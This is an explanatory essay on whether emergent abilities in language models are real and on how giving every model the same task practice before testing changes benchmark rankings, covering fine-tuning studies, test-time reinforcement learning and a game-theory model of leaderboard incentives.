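A rival explanation of emergence was already well known. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that models improve smoothly and that researchers' choice of metric makes the improvement look sudden.

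Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models get larger, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent, while the average number of wrong digits falls in equal steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Counting only fully correct answers can therefore make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

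Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they tested GPT-3 models on arithmetic. They also reviewed the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that over 92 per cent relied on one of two metrics. One gives a mark only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

For multiple choice, Schaeffer and colleagues recommended the Brier score. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. These sums are then averaged over all questions. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that always gives 25 per cent to each of four options scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. When they switched to this score, the apparent emergence in Google's LaMDA models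 disappeared.

On MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a sharp improvement between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs when they used the Brier score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found the same in models they trained themselves. The models' accuracy, Brier score and probability of the correct answer on MMLU all stayed at chance until their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell to about 2.2, and then started to improve.

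The Brier score fell somewhat before then, but Du and colleagues point out that the models were not necessarily learning any answers. If the correct letters are evenly spread, a model that always assigns a probability of 70 per cent to A and 10 per cent to each of the other three letters will have a Brier score of about 1.02. If it instead assigns 25 per cent to every letter, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the correct answers.

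The format experiment is stronger evidence against the metric explanation. ARC and HellaSwag show no emergence in the cloze format, even though accuracy is an all-or-nothing metric there too. As multiple-choice tests, they show a jump between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs, which remains when performance is measured with the Brier score instead. Because the jump depends on the question format rather than the metric, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend the cloze format for using small models to predict how much knowledge larger models will have.

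Format can't be the whole explanation either. Du and colleagues also tested their models on RACE, a reading test with a multiple-choice format much like MMLU's, and accuracy rose smoothly from the start. They suspect that this is because RACE is easier: it supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge at the level of school, university or professional exams. But difficulty alone would not explain why the same ARC questions give a smooth curve in one format and a jump in the other. Perhaps an unfamiliar format holds a small model back only when the question is already hard for it. Accuracy on GSM8K began to rise at the same loss as on MMLU, but GSM8K has no answer options, so the relevant practice there must be in working through problems.

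The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly accepts the metric explanation for some reported cases but not all. It leaves open which of the remaining jumps reflect real changes in a model's internal workings.

### What fine-tuned models can predict about untuned ones

A curve drawn through fine-tuned models describes models that have each just had intensive practice at one task. People who worry about emergence usually want to know whether the next general-purpose model, as released, will be able to do something that today's models cannot. If a 410-million-parameter model rises above chance on MMLU after practising on 64,000 examples, that doesn't mean anyone could have predicted when a model without that practice would do so.

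Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge the distinction and suggest that specialist curves may be preferable for some purposes, including safety. This is reasonable if the concern is that someone will fine-tune a model for a harmful task, since specialist curves describe that threat directly, but they are less reassuring about abilities that might appear without anyone training for them.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to get from specialists back to generalists. They fine-tuned partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models, on varying amounts of data from four benchmarks. As in the other experiments, fine-tuning moved the point of emergence towards weaker models, and more data moved it further. They described the relationship with this equation:

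E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

E is the pretraining loss at which accuracy starts to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and C are constants estimated from the data. To predict E for an untuned model, one fits the curve to fine-tuned models and extrapolates it to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve using only models with 3 billion parameters, which scored at or near chance without fine-tuning, and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions were accurate on all four benchmarks. On MMLU they held for models with up to 4.3 times as much compute, and on GSM8K up to 3.9 times, but on the other two only about twice as much. Fine-tuned models can therefore help predict how larger models will perform without fine-tuning, but only up to a few times more compute, and only if the researcher varies the amount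 of practice instead of giving every model the same large amount.

Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence. It might bring out an ability the model already had or speed up the learning of a new one. The first explanation fits the multiple-choice results, where the models had the knowledge but could not express it. The second is at least as plausible for GSM8K, where the models practised on hundreds of thousands of worked problems.

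Chance also plays a part, according to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers replaced the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, with random numbers and retrained it on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, changing only the random numbers. With 5 per cent MMLU data, most of the models scored close to zero because they could not produce a valid answer letter. With 10 per cent, the models split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With more than 20 per cent, all of them reached roughly that level or better. A model three times larger did so consistently with 10 per cent.

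More practice therefore had about the same effect as a larger model, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would predict. But near the threshold, one model could succeed while an identical one with the same data and compute failed. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so a curve may jump because one run failed and the next succeeded, even though the probability of success was rising gradually. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric.

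Practice can't lower the threshold indefinitely. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had practised on. Single-layer models added numbers of the practised lengths perfectly but always failed on longer ones, however wide the researchers made the models.

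## Later tests, a model of developers' incentives, and reception

Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt next joined Guanhua Zhang, of the same institute, to ask whether the adjustment could resolve another complaint about benchmarks, that they contradict one another. In image recognition, a model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on others too, even when the scores change a great deal. Rankings of language models are much less consistent across benchmarks. If unequal practice is part of the reason, giving every model the same practice before each test should make the rankings agree more.

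### Rankings before and after fine-tuning

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned each of 61 models separately on the training sets of 24 benchmarks before testing it, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They call this procedure train-before-test, and they call a model's performance under it the model's potential. To save memory, they trained only a small number of parameters added to each model, whereas the 2024 paper updated all of each model's parameters. They also picked the best of three learning rates for every model and benchmark.

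They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is based on the order of each pair of models. If one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, both put A above B and A above C, but they order B and C differently. τ is the number of pairs ordered the same way minus the number ordered differently, divided by the total number of pairs, so here it is (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

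For the models as released, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks ranked roughly one pair of models in four in opposite orders. After fine-tuning, the average was 0.76, which lowered that share to about one pair in eight. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Putting five worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning raised the average only to 0.61.

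Zhang and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the whole table of scores. This method finds the factor that accounts for the most variation, then the next, and so on. The first factor accounted for 70 per cent of the variation before fine-tuning and 86 per cent after. Among the Qwen models alone, it accounted for 93 per cent. The first factor also rises with pretraining compute. These results suggest that much of the apparent specialisation, with one model better at reading and another at mathematics, came from differences in task practice.

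Much of the agreement, however, comes from differences in model size. The models range from 70 million to about 14 billion parameters, and almost any reasonable test will rank the largest above the smallest. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison among models of similar size.

| Parameters (billions) | Average τ as released | Average τ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
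| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Fine-tuning helps in every group, but a τ of 0.28 means that two benchmarks disagree about more than a third of the pairs. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because similar models have similar scores and chance can easily reverse their order. Still, people choosing a model usually have a size in mind already, and for them the method is much less decisive than the headline figure suggests.

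The choice of benchmarks may make the method look slightly better than it is. Zhang and colleagues started with 37 benchmarks that had at least 1,000 training examples. They dropped seven that required generated answers, because these took a lot of compute to run and were too hard for the smallest models, and another six because of anomalies. On five of those six, more than a fifth of the models had failed to improve after fine-tuning, so the study leaves out some of the cases where the method worked least well. Dropping the sixth, Paws-EN, probably had the opposite effect. Before fine-tuning, its ranking ran opposite to those of nearly all the other benchmarks, so keeping it would have lowered the starting figure.

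### Does fine-tuning reveal ability or overwrite it?

Rankings could also converge because fine-tuning overwrites real differences between models, for example by teaching mathematics to models that were worse at it.

Zhang and colleagues reply by measuring each model's perplexity before any fine-tuning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. They used Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and abstracts of scientific papers, all from 2025 and therefore too recent for any of the models to have trained on. For base models, the ranking by perplexity before fine-tuning closely matched the ranking by benchmark score after it, with an average τ of 0.78, so fine-tuning can't have created that order.

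For instruction-tuned models the figure was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The reply is therefore convincing mainly for base models, and even there only partly. Perplexity and potential both improve with compute, so a strong correlation between them shows that fine-tuning keeps well-trained large models ahead of small ones, which few people doubted. It is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning preserves a skill, such as solving mathematics problems, that hardly affects how well a model predicts an encyclopedia.

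Wang and Heckel (2026), two researchers at the Technical University of Munich, tested mathematical reasoning more directly in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They replaced the training set with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They first rewarded correct answers to a single question, which teaches the model what a response should look like. They then had the model answer each of the benchmark's own questions 32 times and rewarded whichever answer was most common, without using the correct answers.

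It is harder to argue that this method teaches mathematics, because it supplies only one correct answer. A model might give the right answer to a question in 14 of its 32 attempts and scatter the other 18 over many wrong ones. The right answer wins the vote, and training then makes the model give it nearly every time, raising its average score on that question from 44 per cent to almost 100. If a wrong answer had won the vote, training would have reinforced that answer instead.

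Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba base model specialised in mathematics, and to versions of it that various groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In previously published results, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After all the models received the same reinforcement learning, this lead almost disappeared, and the base model overtook several of the fine-tuned versions. The published scores came from different papers, so some of the 27 points may reflect differences in testing methods.

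On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a base Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a published score of 0.6 per cent, while a fine-tuned version scored 50.0. After Wang and Heckel's procedure, the base model scored 40.5 and the fine-tuned version 46.3. The base model is unlikely to have gained 40 points by learning mathematics from one worked answer and its own guesses, so its raw score was probably a poor measure of its ability.

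One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the output of a much stronger model, stayed ahead of the base model even after both had received the same treatment. This is useful evidence on the objection because it shows that equal practice doesn't remove every difference. Wang and Heckel take it as a sign that learning from a stronger model can add reasoning ability that task practice cannot.

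Some of the differences that disappeared may still have been real. In the example of the 32 attempts, the model could give the right answer but did so less than half the time. A rival that gave it every time would be more useful to anyone who asks only once, and the procedure removes that advantage. Whether the advantage counts as ability or as familiarity with the task is partly a matter of definition.

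Because the procedure trains on the test questions, Wang and Heckel also checked for overfitting by training several models on half of MATH500 and testing them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. The procedure also took less time than ordinary fine-tuning. For a small Qwen model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while fine-tuning on the mathematics data from the 2024 paper took 32 times as long.

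Majority voting rewards a model for giving consistent answers, even when they are wrong. On a test of medical diagnosis, one model trained without the labelled example therefore learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93 per cent of the time. The method also works poorly for code generation because two correct programs rarely look alike.

Wang and Heckel raise a further problem for train-before-test in its original form. They fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its score on MATH500 varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. That is nearly as large as the 19-point lead on GSM8K that the 2024 paper sought to explain. With their own method, changing the labelled example moved the score by less than one point. The choice of data would not affect comparisons if it raised or lowered every model's score equally, and an experiment on one model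 can't show whether it changes rankings. But anyone who reports a model's potential should say which data they used to fine-tune it.

Soft contamination, in which training data contains reworded or equivalent versions of test questions, is harder for either method to handle. Filters that search for matching text will miss it. A model trained on such data has both practiced the task and seen something close to the answer. Giving other models the same practice through fine-tuning removes the first advantage but may leave the second, so a lead that remains after fine-tuning does not always reflect greater ability.

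### Models as released

Most people use a model as its developer released it. If one model does better because its developer prepared it well, its users benefit from that preparation and have no reason to discount it.

Zhang and colleagues accept this. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang says direct evaluation is the better guide for someone who wants a model that works immediately, while train-before-test is for someone who will fine-tune the model on new data, or for a developer deciding which partly trained model to continue with. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) recommended making train-before-test a default part of benchmarking in the first version of their paper, but they now present it as a complement to direct evaluation.

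They also argue that direct evaluation is a poor guide even for its intended purpose, because no benchmark matches a user's task exactly and rankings on released models transfer badly. This criticism is fair, but train-before-test doesn't solve the problem for users who won't fine-tune. The average τ of 0.76 measures agreement between rankings in which every model had been fine-tuned for both tasks, so it can't be used to predict how models will rank on a new task without fine-tuning.

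### Leaderboards as a game

The discussion so far treats practice as something that has already happened. But developers also respond to how others will test their models. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) used game theory to study this response in *Leaderboard Incentives*.

In their model, a benchmark designer moves first and announces how much fine-tuning, t, every submitted model will receive before the test. Direct evaluation is the case where t is zero. Each developer has a model with a fixed underlying quality, q, which the developers know and the designer does not. The developers then choose at the same time how much extra effort, e, to spend on practice for this benchmark. A model's score depends on q and on the total practice, e + t. A developer receives a reward R for the model's rank and pays a cost c(e), so the payoff is

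R − c(e)

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing only their own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers compete for a first place worth 10, and second place is worth nothing. Each unit of effort reduces a developer's payoff by 1, and the weaker model needs 3 units to overtake the stronger one. If neither developer makes any effort, the weaker one can gain 10 by using 3 units, so this is not an equilibrium. The stronger developer can then retake the lead with little effort. Both keep adding effort until the weaker developer would need to use more than first place is worth and does better to stop. The stronger developer can then improve its payoff by stopping too, which returns both to the start.

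Chen and colleagues prove this for any number of developers. They first show that in any equilibrium, a better model never scores below a worse one. The developer in last place therefore gets nothing for any effort and should make none. The next one up stays ahead without effort, so it should make none either, and the same reasoning runs all the way to the top. The only possible equilibrium is one where nobody practises, and it holds only if

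c(e_r) ≥ R_(r−1) − R_r for every rank r from 2 down to last place

Here e_r is the least effort that would move the model in place r above the model in place r − 1. In words, overtaking the next model must take at least as much effort as the higher place is worth.

The fine-tuning that Chen and colleagues call tune-before-test works by raising e_r, because practice has diminishing returns. If the designer's fine-tuning raised the weaker developer's requirement in the example from 3 units to 12, overtaking would take more than the 10 units it brings. Neither developer would then practise, and the ranking would follow quality.

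The abstract states that current benchmarks produce games with no Nash equilibrium, but the theorem is narrower. It rules out an equilibrium only if at least one developer could profitably overtake the next. Where a higher rank is worth little or the models are far apart, direct evaluation already has the same equilibrium. The theorem also covers only developers who each choose a fixed amount of effort, not those who choose at random among several amounts. Chen and colleagues argue that profitable overtaking is most likely where scores are bunched together, because leading models have nearly mastered a test or because all of them still fail it.

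The result on tune-before-test depends on three main conditions. First, the better model must score higher when both have had equal practice. Second, practice must have diminishing returns and a ceiling. Third, the extra practice a weaker model needs to match a stronger one must not shrink as the target score rises. The cost of effort must also rise at least in proportion to the effort, and ties must not favour the weaker model.

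Chen and colleagues checked the three conditions on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using size as a stand-in for quality. On Winogrande, a test of common sense, the curves of accuracy against practice were consistent with all three conditions. Without tuning, 18 extra training steps, or 144 examples, would have been enough to change the ranking. After every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps. The last figure is extrapolated from fitted curves, so its exact size means little, but tuning clearly made the ranking harder to change.

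However, this check is easy to pass, because models from one family differ mainly in size and the larger one would be expected to stay ahead. Leaderboards matter most when rival companies submit models of similar size. Zhang and colleagues' comparison suggests that such models often have no common order across benchmarks, even after fine-tuning, in which case ranking them by quality means ranking them by quality at a single task.

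The game also simplifies by assuming that practice raises a model's score without changing its quality. In reality, text chosen to resemble a benchmark can teach a model about the benchmark's subject, as the Apple experiments on pretraining data suggest, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill seems to have gained a lasting benefit from training aimed at reasoning. A rule that discouraged all such training would therefore discourage some real improvement.

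Developers who know that a leaderboard will fine-tune each model could also try to build models that respond especially well to that fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may blur the difference between a model's general ability and its capacity to adapt during the evaluation. They also leave out noisy scores and uncertainty about competitors. More broadly, they write that benchmark design "is also incentive design" in the lay summary of *Leaderboard Incentives* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

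### Uptake and alternatives

Zhang and colleagues run a public leaderboard, LM-Harmony, that ranks models by potential. In its introduction, they compare choosing a model to choosing between a weaker student who crammed for the test and a stronger one who arrived underprepared, and they argue that existing leaderboards mostly reward the weaker student.

There are two practical obstacles to wider use. Many recent benchmarks come without training data, and some companies do not make it easy for outsiders to fine-tune their commercial models. Zhang and colleagues ask benchmark designers to publish training data and argue that the second problem lies with the companies. Wang and Heckel's method largely removes the first obstacle, but it does not help with the second because it still has to update the model's parameters.

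In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues at Stanford and Harvard take up the idea of training on the test task but propose a different remedy. They are concerned with the abilities that no benchmark measures. A developer who knows which tasks count will concentrate on those, even if the questions stay secret. They therefore suggest that evaluators draw the tasks at random from a private pool. A developer who can't predict the tasks does best by improving at everything that might come up.

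Drawing only a few tasks at random makes test scores noisy, but drawing many reveals more of the pool each time. Truong and colleagues show that developers can gradually learn what the evaluator tends to ask and specialise again, unless the evaluator keeps adding new kinds of task. However, their approach can be used on models that outsiders cannot fine-tune, and it gives developers a reason to work on abilities outside the published tests. Tune-before-test reduces the benefit of practising for a known task, but it does not directly reward improvement on unmeasured ones.

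Hardt has since published a book on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be repaired. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. Train-before-test is a repair of this kind, since it keeps the existing questions and scoring and changes only the training that models receive before the test.
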